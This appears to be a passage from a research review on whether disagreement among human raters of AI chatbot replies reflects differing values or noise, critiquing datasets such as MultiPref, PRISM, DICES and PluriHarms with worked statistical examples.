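- Differing tastes in length: 60% of raters like long replies and 40% like short ones. They pick the length they like 90% of the time, and choose at random when the lengths match.
- Differing values: 60% of raters put comfort first and 40% put candor first. They pick the matching reply 90% of the time, whatever its length.

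| Expected result | Shared values with noise | Tastes in length | Differing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle reply longer: share choosing it | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Gentle reply longer: agreement rate | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Gentle reply longer: self-agreement | 51% | 82% | 82% |
| Matched length: share choosing gentle | 58% | 50% | 58% |
| Matched length: agreement rate | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| Matched length: self-agreement | 51% | 50% | 82% |
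| Matched length: correct predictions on new pairs | 54% | 50% | 90% |

For the last row, the researchers see which kind of reply a rater chose more often in 15 of her matched pairs, and predict that she will choose that kind in the other ten.

When the gentle reply is longer, all three populations have the same vote shares and the same agreement rate. Self-agreement distinguishes noise from the two kinds of lasting difference, and the matched pairs then distinguish tastes in length from values. The researchers could make this second distinction clearer by adding pairs in which the frank reply is longer, because raters who choose by length would reverse their choice between gentle and frank.

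Each self-agreement figure would be based on 2,000 repeats, so sampling error is unlikely to hide a 31-point difference. A real population would probably have a mix of all three causes and produce results between those in the columns.

Even the right-hand column is compatible with shared values. Some raters may choose the frank reply because they think delaying bad news makes people more anxious. The researchers should ask raters which reply would leave the user less distressed a week later. If each group names the reply it originally chose, both may be trying to comfort her. If both groups think the gentle reply would cause less distress and one still chooses the frank reply, that group apparently gives candor more weight.

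Some weeks before raters compare replies, researchers could ask them whether they would want their own doctor to tell them bad news directly. If most of those who say yes later choose frank replies, and most of those who say no choose gentle ones, a difference in values becomes more plausible. The researchers could also ask how strongly raters prefer the replies they choose, to see whether the two groups object to each other's choices.

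### Vague and context-dependent values

These tests might be too strict for the values people have. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) defines values as enduring beliefs about what is important and describes stability across situations as a core assumption of theories of human values. Yet someone may reasonably want different things in different situations, such as candor from a doctor and comfort from a friend.

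Suppose a rater picks the frank reply 90% of the time on medical pairs and 10% of the time on pairs about friendships. If she judges equal numbers of each, she picks the frank reply half the time overall, and researchers may think she is guessing. But she would repeat 82% of her choices if shown the same pairs again, and her answers to some medical pairs would predict her answers to others. This is a good reason to run the tests separately for each context. Researchers should choose the contexts beforehand, because with enough subdivisions almost any set of choices can look principled.

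Vague preferences are harder to accommodate. A rater may think candor matters somewhat more than comfort without having an exact tradeoff in mind. Her answers to close pairs will vary, so a strict cutoff for self-agreement would exclude her even if she leaned toward candor across dozens of pairs. It is better to treat consistency as a matter of degree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* does this when it suggests weighting partly consistent responses instead of discarding them.

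A study that fails to find the full pattern doesn't refute the claim that values differ. In the invented example at the start, differing values would produce the pattern only 60% of the time, and its absence would lower the probability that values differ from 25% to 12%. But if a value is so sensitive to context that it produces no pattern anywhere, a developer who wanted to respect it couldn't tell how.

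### The burden of proof

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that practitioners silence minority perspectives when they treat disagreement as noise and take a majority vote. Demanding evidence of differing values could have the same effect. Small groups supply few raters, and developers who assume that disagreement is noise until proven otherwise will overrule these groups by default.

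The law of likelihood does not make noise the default among the possible explanations for disagreement. A developer who wants to average a disagreement away also needs evidence that it is noise, such as annotators often changing their answers when they see the same pair again.

Developers often have to act before they have that evidence, and the right decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose there is a 12% chance that a split reflects values, and that overriding a minority's values would be ten times as bad as preserving some noise. The expected harm is 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 from averaging and 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 from preserving the split. The developer should therefore preserve it, even though differing values are probably not the cause. This justifies caution about discarding answers but gives no reason to believe that values differ.

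Some researchers instead check whether the minority's answer can be justified. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) counts a minority label as a valid point of view if someone can explain and justify it. By this standard, most of the disagreements it examined in two datasets were valid. But a rater who clicks at random will often pick an answer that someone else could defend, so meeting this standard doesn't show that the rater held that view.

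Repeated and related judgements make a minority's values harder to overlook. Suppose only ten of the 200 raters in the candor experiment put candor first, and all 200 pick their preferred kind of reply 90% of the time. On matched pairs, frank replies would get 14% of the votes and would almost always lose. The agreement rate would be 76%, not far below the 82% expected if everyone put comfort first. But each of the ten would choose the frank reply on about 22 of the 25 matched pairs, while the other raters would typically choose it on two or three. Researchers could therefore identify the minority from its members' choices.

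### Why high agreement does not show shared values

High agreement would not show that the raters share values, either. Suppose that 95 of 100 pairs are about coding and five are about candor and comfort. If raters agree on 80% of the coding pairs but divide evenly on the other five, the overall agreement rate is 78.5%, only 1.5 points lower than if they had agreed on 80% of all the pairs.

The raters may also be too similar. Even if a developer recruits at random, a panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The chance is higher if the developer recruits from one country or profession where the group is rare, or rejects applicants who disagree with the staff's judgements.

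Researchers can't be sure from reading a pair of responses that it involves the values they have in mind. A pair that looks like a choice between tradition and independence may involve neither for the people who judge it. Han and colleagues first had a language model write responses meant to express particular values, but only 11.25% matched the intended value. They also tested samples from two existing datasets that label texts by value. When people rated how close the texts were to their own thoughts, only 5% of the items in one sample and 10% in the other matched their labels.

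Raters can also agree because they overlook something they would otherwise disagree about. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared emotional-support replies in the style of a friend with replies in the style of a therapist. The friend-style replies more often endorsed the user's view, and the therapist-style replies more often encouraged a different one. Participants had difficulty identifying endorsement even when asked to look for it, and they rated the two styles about equally helpful and desirable. Some may believe that a supportive reply should take the user's side, and others that it should challenge the user, but they could hardly express that disagreement in their ratings if they didn't notice which reply did which.

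## What data on identified raters show

Most of these tests require knowing who made each choice. Several studies record this, and some also collect raters' demographics or measure their values separately. But none reports how often the same person gives the same answer to the same item on a later day, so their data can't directly separate lasting differences between raters from noise.

### Crowdworkers and experts

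In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026) used these data in *Whose Gold?* to test whether it matters which kind of rater a developer hires. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and preferred opposite responses on 9.2%.

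Jha also compared the researchers who built MT-Bench with the experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups' verdicts differed on 30.5% and were opposite on 8.5%.

Two pairs of raters from a single group would also disagree fairly often, so these figures do not by themselves show that the groups judge differently. Suppose crowdworkers and experts are interchangeable, and that on half the response pairs each rater has an 80% chance of preferring the better response, a 10% chance of calling a tie and a 10% chance of preferring the worse one. On the other half, the chances are 40%, 30% and 30%.

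| | MultiPref | Interchangeable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts give different verdicts | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Both groups are unanimous | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Unanimous groups give different verdicts | 23.6% | 18.1% |
| Unanimous groups prefer opposite responses | 9.2% | 7.5% |

Most of the apparent difference between the groups could therefore arise even if crowdworkers and experts did not differ. Jha could check this by splitting the four raters into random pairs and measuring how often the pairs contradict each other.

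Skill may explain some of the rest, since experts should notice more errors. But Jha did not check which group was right, and the experts often disagreed with each other, which suggests that expertise did not lead them to a single answer. The groups also diverged about equally often whether the two models were close in overall quality or far apart. This is only weak evidence against the skill explanation, because a model's average quality is a poor guide to the quality of any particular response. On MT-Bench, the researchers who wrote the questions may also have known better what a good answer should do.

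Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by less than 3 percentage points and left the ranking of six models unchanged. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place if there were ten models spread over the same range. Even so, the two groups favored broadly the same models, so any difference in their values had little effect on the averages.

### PRISM

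Jha tried to make the same comparison with PRISM but could not, because each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values and how they wanted AI systems to behave, then talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a controversial subject. In each conversation, they scored up to four opening replies, drawn from a pool of 21 models, on a scale from 1 to 100 whose numbers they couldn't see.

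Most participants said that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They differed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, and the average rating for that was 54. But these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular replies. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have obscured the connection.

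The models' rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. But participants wrote their own prompts, so a model might do better in one region because people there ask about subjects it handles well. Rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 participants.

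Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. The researchers report that preferences still differed between people when the prompt was the same. But participants who asked the same question would usually have seen different replies, so this doesn't show that they would have disagreed about the same replies.

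Even the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice. The researchers infer that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but this figure is weak evidence for it. Participants chose from up to four replies, and the best model overall does not give the best reply every time, so people with identical values would often have picked another model's reply.

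PRISM has no shared items, so it has no rate of agreement between raters to compare with self-agreement. It is useful because it links each person's choices to what they said they wanted, and later research used this link to test personalization.

### Safety ratings by demographic group

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one part of the dataset, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 called conversations unsafe 33% of the time.

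DICES avoids PRISM's main problem because all its raters judged the same material. But its overall safety label combines answers to 16 questions, and a single "yes" makes a conversation unsafe. If raters had a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, and these mistakes were independent, they would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. The overall label could therefore be much noisier than the individual answers.

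In-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of conversations, the experts rated the conversation unsafe and the majority rated it safe; in 4%, it was the reverse. These experts write the guidelines for safety ratings, so they may have been applying a stricter policy rather than expressing different values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

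Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed 252 raters' judgements of 1,340 conversations from the same project. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to the exchange.

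This is a plausible case of people giving different weight to a harm. But with so few raters, the 95% interval for the 34-point difference runs from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration. Raters may have interpreted it differently too, since the chatbot could have been approving of lynching or failing to understand.

Across the whole dataset, race and gender had no clear effects by themselves, but some combinations of the two did. For instance, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a safety problem, while East Asian women were less likely to call a conversation unsafe.

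A statistical model with separate terms for each rater and each conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The small increase suggests that demographics add little once we know the individual rater. It is difficult to tell from this analysis how much demographics explain in total, because the rater terms already include any general strictness that comes with a rater's age or background.

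Homan and colleagues also report that, without the rater and conversation terms, the demographic terms and the phase of data collection account for 28% to 30% of the variation. This figure probably overstates the role of demographics, since the last phase used different conversations from the first two.

The first two phases used the same 990 conversations, and 13 people took part in both, so the dataset may contain accidental repeats in which one person judged the same conversation twice. Any such repeats could be used to estimate self-agreement, though only from a small sample.

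### Attitudes and toxicity

Race and age are only rough proxies for values, so earlier research on toxic language also measured attitudes. Homan and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues had 641 people rate 15 social media posts and 173 people rate about 600 posts. They compared the ratings with the raters' demographics, attitudes and beliefs.

These characteristics were related to whether raters flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, but the relation was weaker for vulgar posts and posts written in African American English. If the raters had differed only in general strictness, we would expect a similar relation for all three kinds of post. This suggests that their reactions depended on what the posts were about, which is closer to what we would expect if their values differed.

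### Stated values and harm

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured values in more detail. They had 100 Americans rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. Most requests were borderline because the researchers wanted cases on which people would disagree. Before rating the requests, participants completed questionnaires about their basic values, moral concerns and capacity for empathy.

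The participants' demographics and questionnaire answers together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Allowing these traits to interact, so that education could matter more for some people than for others, raised the figure to 6.9%. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or self-harm, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation is between requests, which limits how much any rater trait could explain.

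People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These differences could reflect different values or different ways of using a 100-point scale.

A more informative test is whether people with different values react differently to particular kinds of harm. Participants who put power and authority above the welfare of others were more sensitive to sexual content and less sensitive to harm to children. But these effects were tiny. A difference of one standard deviation in values changed the effect of a similar difference in content by 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations of the harm rating.

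So PluriHarms provides some evidence that participants' judgements are related to their separately measured values, but the link is weak. Noise may be part of the reason, since short questionnaires measure values imprecisely and many participants gave quite different scores to similar requests. Because participants didn't rate the same request twice, we can't tell how much stronger the link would be without the noise.

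### Responses that express different values

Raters can show a difference in values only if the responses they compare differ on those values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model nearly always writes secular replies, a dataset of its responses will not reveal this difference.

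The researchers tested 21 models on 60 everyday requests, such as writing help and travel recommendations. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which contrast traditional with secular values, and physical and economic security with self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four replies to the same English request expressed traditional values or a concern for security.

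If two responses express much the same values, disagreement about which is better is less likely to be about those values, so low agreement on such pairs is weak evidence of value pluralism.

To measure differences in people's values, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose among a balanced response, two responses from opposite ends of a value dimension, and a standard response from Meta's Llama model. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests and received an average score on each dimension. Most scores were near the middle, but many people in every country leaned clearly toward one side. The researchers calculated that the models' English responses matched only 41% of people's scores.

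The design is much better suited to finding value differences than ordinary preference pairs are, but the scores probably exaggerate how much people differ. About 70% of the requests concerned these two dimensions, so a participant would have seen roughly seven on each. If participants chose at random between responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages over seven choices would have a standard deviation of 0.15, and about a quarter of participants would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. Their scores would also cluster around the middle, as the real ones did.

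Zhang and colleagues could estimate how much of the spread is real by scoring each participant separately on two halves of the requests. If people who chose traditional responses in one half also tended to choose them in the other, chance would not explain the pattern.

The researchers also released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons. They asked a model to write responses representing diverse values, which raised the share of response sets containing a traditional option from 15% to 60% on their everyday requests. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to measure agreement. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, which makes it possible to test whether a person's choices carry over to new prompts. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which could help separate differences in values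 from different readings of the task.

### Models trained on different groups' feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested whether group differences affect the models that developers train. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

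Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of rating categories and are probably differences in odds, so they don't mean average scores differed by that much.

People within the same group often disagreed too. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group the researchers compared. If liberals and conservatives had settled and opposite standards, we would expect much more agreement within each group.

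The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from each group and had another AI model score their responses. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. Scores also differed by about 5 points between models trained on White and Black participants' feedback. Models trained on women's feedback were about 3 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

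These results show that the choice of raters can change a model's behavior, which matters to developers whatever the cause. They are less clear evidence about values. Conservative and Black participants called more responses emotionally aware, and models trained on their ratings wrote less emotionally aware responses, according to the automated judge. This could happen if those participants had a lower threshold for applying the label, even if they cared about emotional awareness as much as other participants did.

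Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating, and they argue that disagreement therefore carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, reducing toxicity by 0.229 compared with 0.242 for keeping them all. An average discards who disagreed with whom, and a developer would also use one if the disagreement were noise.

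### What a rater's past choices add

Demographics usually predict individual judgements poorly, and a person's earlier judgements predict them better. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared language models they had trained to predict a person's answers from demographics, from past answers, or from a "value profile". Another model wrote each profile by reading some of the person's past answers and describing the values that might explain them.

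Raters' past answers were the most useful information for predicting their ratings. On each of the four largest datasets, including DICES, the best value profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in those answers. Demographics added little, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party politics was a strong predictor.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups by the value profile that best predicted their answers. On DICES, just two groups captured 60% of the information that individual profiles provided. This suggests that raters differ in a simple way, but not necessarily in their values. One group might call most conversations unsafe while the other rarely does. A language model asked to explain those habits in terms of values could probably do so, even if some raters had misunderstood the questions. The researchers did not ask the raters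 whether the profiles were accurate.

The results on PRISM, the only one of the six datasets about preferences between chatbot replies, were too noisy for firm conclusions.

PluriHarms also found that GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings better from that person's other ratings than from the group's average. The model was given ratings of 100 requests and asked to predict the person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points when it saw the person's own ratings, 23.3 points when it saw a written value profile based on those ratings, and 25.4 points when it saw the group's average ratings.

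The improvement is substantial, and it holds for requests that the model had not seen the person rate. But some of it may come from differences in how people use the scale. To check, researchers could subtract each person's average rating and test whether the model still predicts which requests that person finds unusually harmful.

### Personalized models and real people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of personalization with chatbot users. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one version on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and another on the same ratings plus a numerical code for each participant, which allowed the model to adapt to that person.

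| Version of the model | Share of first replies chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings and adapted to the participant | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Training on human ratings helped, but adapting the model to the individual added only 3.3 percentage points, a gain of borderline statistical significance. After longer conversations, participants were not significantly more likely to rank the personalized version first, though they rated it about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the version trained on pooled ratings.

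The models based on written descriptions gave the shortest replies, and participants tended to prefer longer ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose these models' replies, so the poor result does not show that stated values are useless.

If people had very different values and the training method could detect them, we would expect personalization to help more. But the typical PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, which may be too few to learn from. Changing preferences are a less likely explanation, because 92% of returning participants agreed that their original description of what they wanted still applied.

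The small benefit is also hard to interpret because Kirk and colleagues did not give participants a model personalized for somebody else. The personalized model may have done better because of the training method rather than because it matched the person.

Participants also rated and ranked the same four conversations in a single sitting. The model they rated highest was the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. Tied ratings and the change of format may explain some of the mismatch, but it suggests that even perfect knowledge of a person's values would often not be enough to predict that person's favorite.

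GPT-4o saw the conversations along with each participant's demographics and self-described values, and it predicted the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Since it always had this personal information, we can't tell how much the information helped.

### Ordinary and contested questions

Evidence that raters differ in their values is stronger for judgements about harm and politics than for ordinary comparisons of helpfulness. People's affiliations predict their answers to political questions well. On safety and harm, a person's past ratings help predict new ones, and separately measured attitudes are somewhat related to what people find offensive or harmful. The toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues studied also included repeated judgements, which showed that much of the disagreement was stable.

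The results are weaker for ordinary preference pairs. On MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts didn't disagree much more often than interchangeable raters would, and personalization helped PRISM participants only slightly.

This comparison is indirect because the studies used different people, questions and scales. In PRISM-X, however, the same people discussed ordinary topics, their values, controversial issues and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM-X found no significant differences between these topics in how much people preferred each version of the model. This is some evidence against the idea that personalization matters more on contested topics, but the models may not have expressed different values even on those topics.

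The subject of a prompt does not reliably indicate whether a preference pair involves values. Two responses to a request for travel advice can involve values if one suggests a pilgrimage and the other a music festival, while two responses about abortion may differ only in length.

Having raters judge some items twice would add more to these studies than asking further demographic questions. If each PluriHarms participant had rated ten requests a second time, the study would have gained 1,000 repeat ratings for about 7% more rating work. In MultiPref and Community Alignment, repeats would let researchers estimate stable disagreement on actual choices between responses. Researchers could already use both datasets to test whether a rater's choices on some pairs predict the same rater's choices on new ones.

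The table shows how far each study goes toward the five results that would support a claim of differing values.

| Study | Repeated judgements | Strong, opposite judgements | Predicting a rater's new judgements | Values measured separately | Controls for task, facts or style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha (MultiPref) | No | Possible, not tested | Possible, not tested | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM and PRISM-X) | Two formats in one sitting | No shared items | Small gain from personalization | Yes, weak link to choices | Length only |
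| Aroyo and colleagues (DICES) | Perhaps a few by accident | Opposite verdicts, strength unknown | Yes, but may reflect strictness | No | No |
| Li and colleagues (PluriHarms) | No | Possible, not tested | Yes, but may reflect use of the scale | Yes, weak link to ratings | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (survey and Community Alignment) | No | Opposite choices, strength unknown | Possible, not tested | No | No |
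| Ali and colleagues | No | Possible, about three raters per item | Too few ratings per person | Political orientation only | Definitions of each quality |
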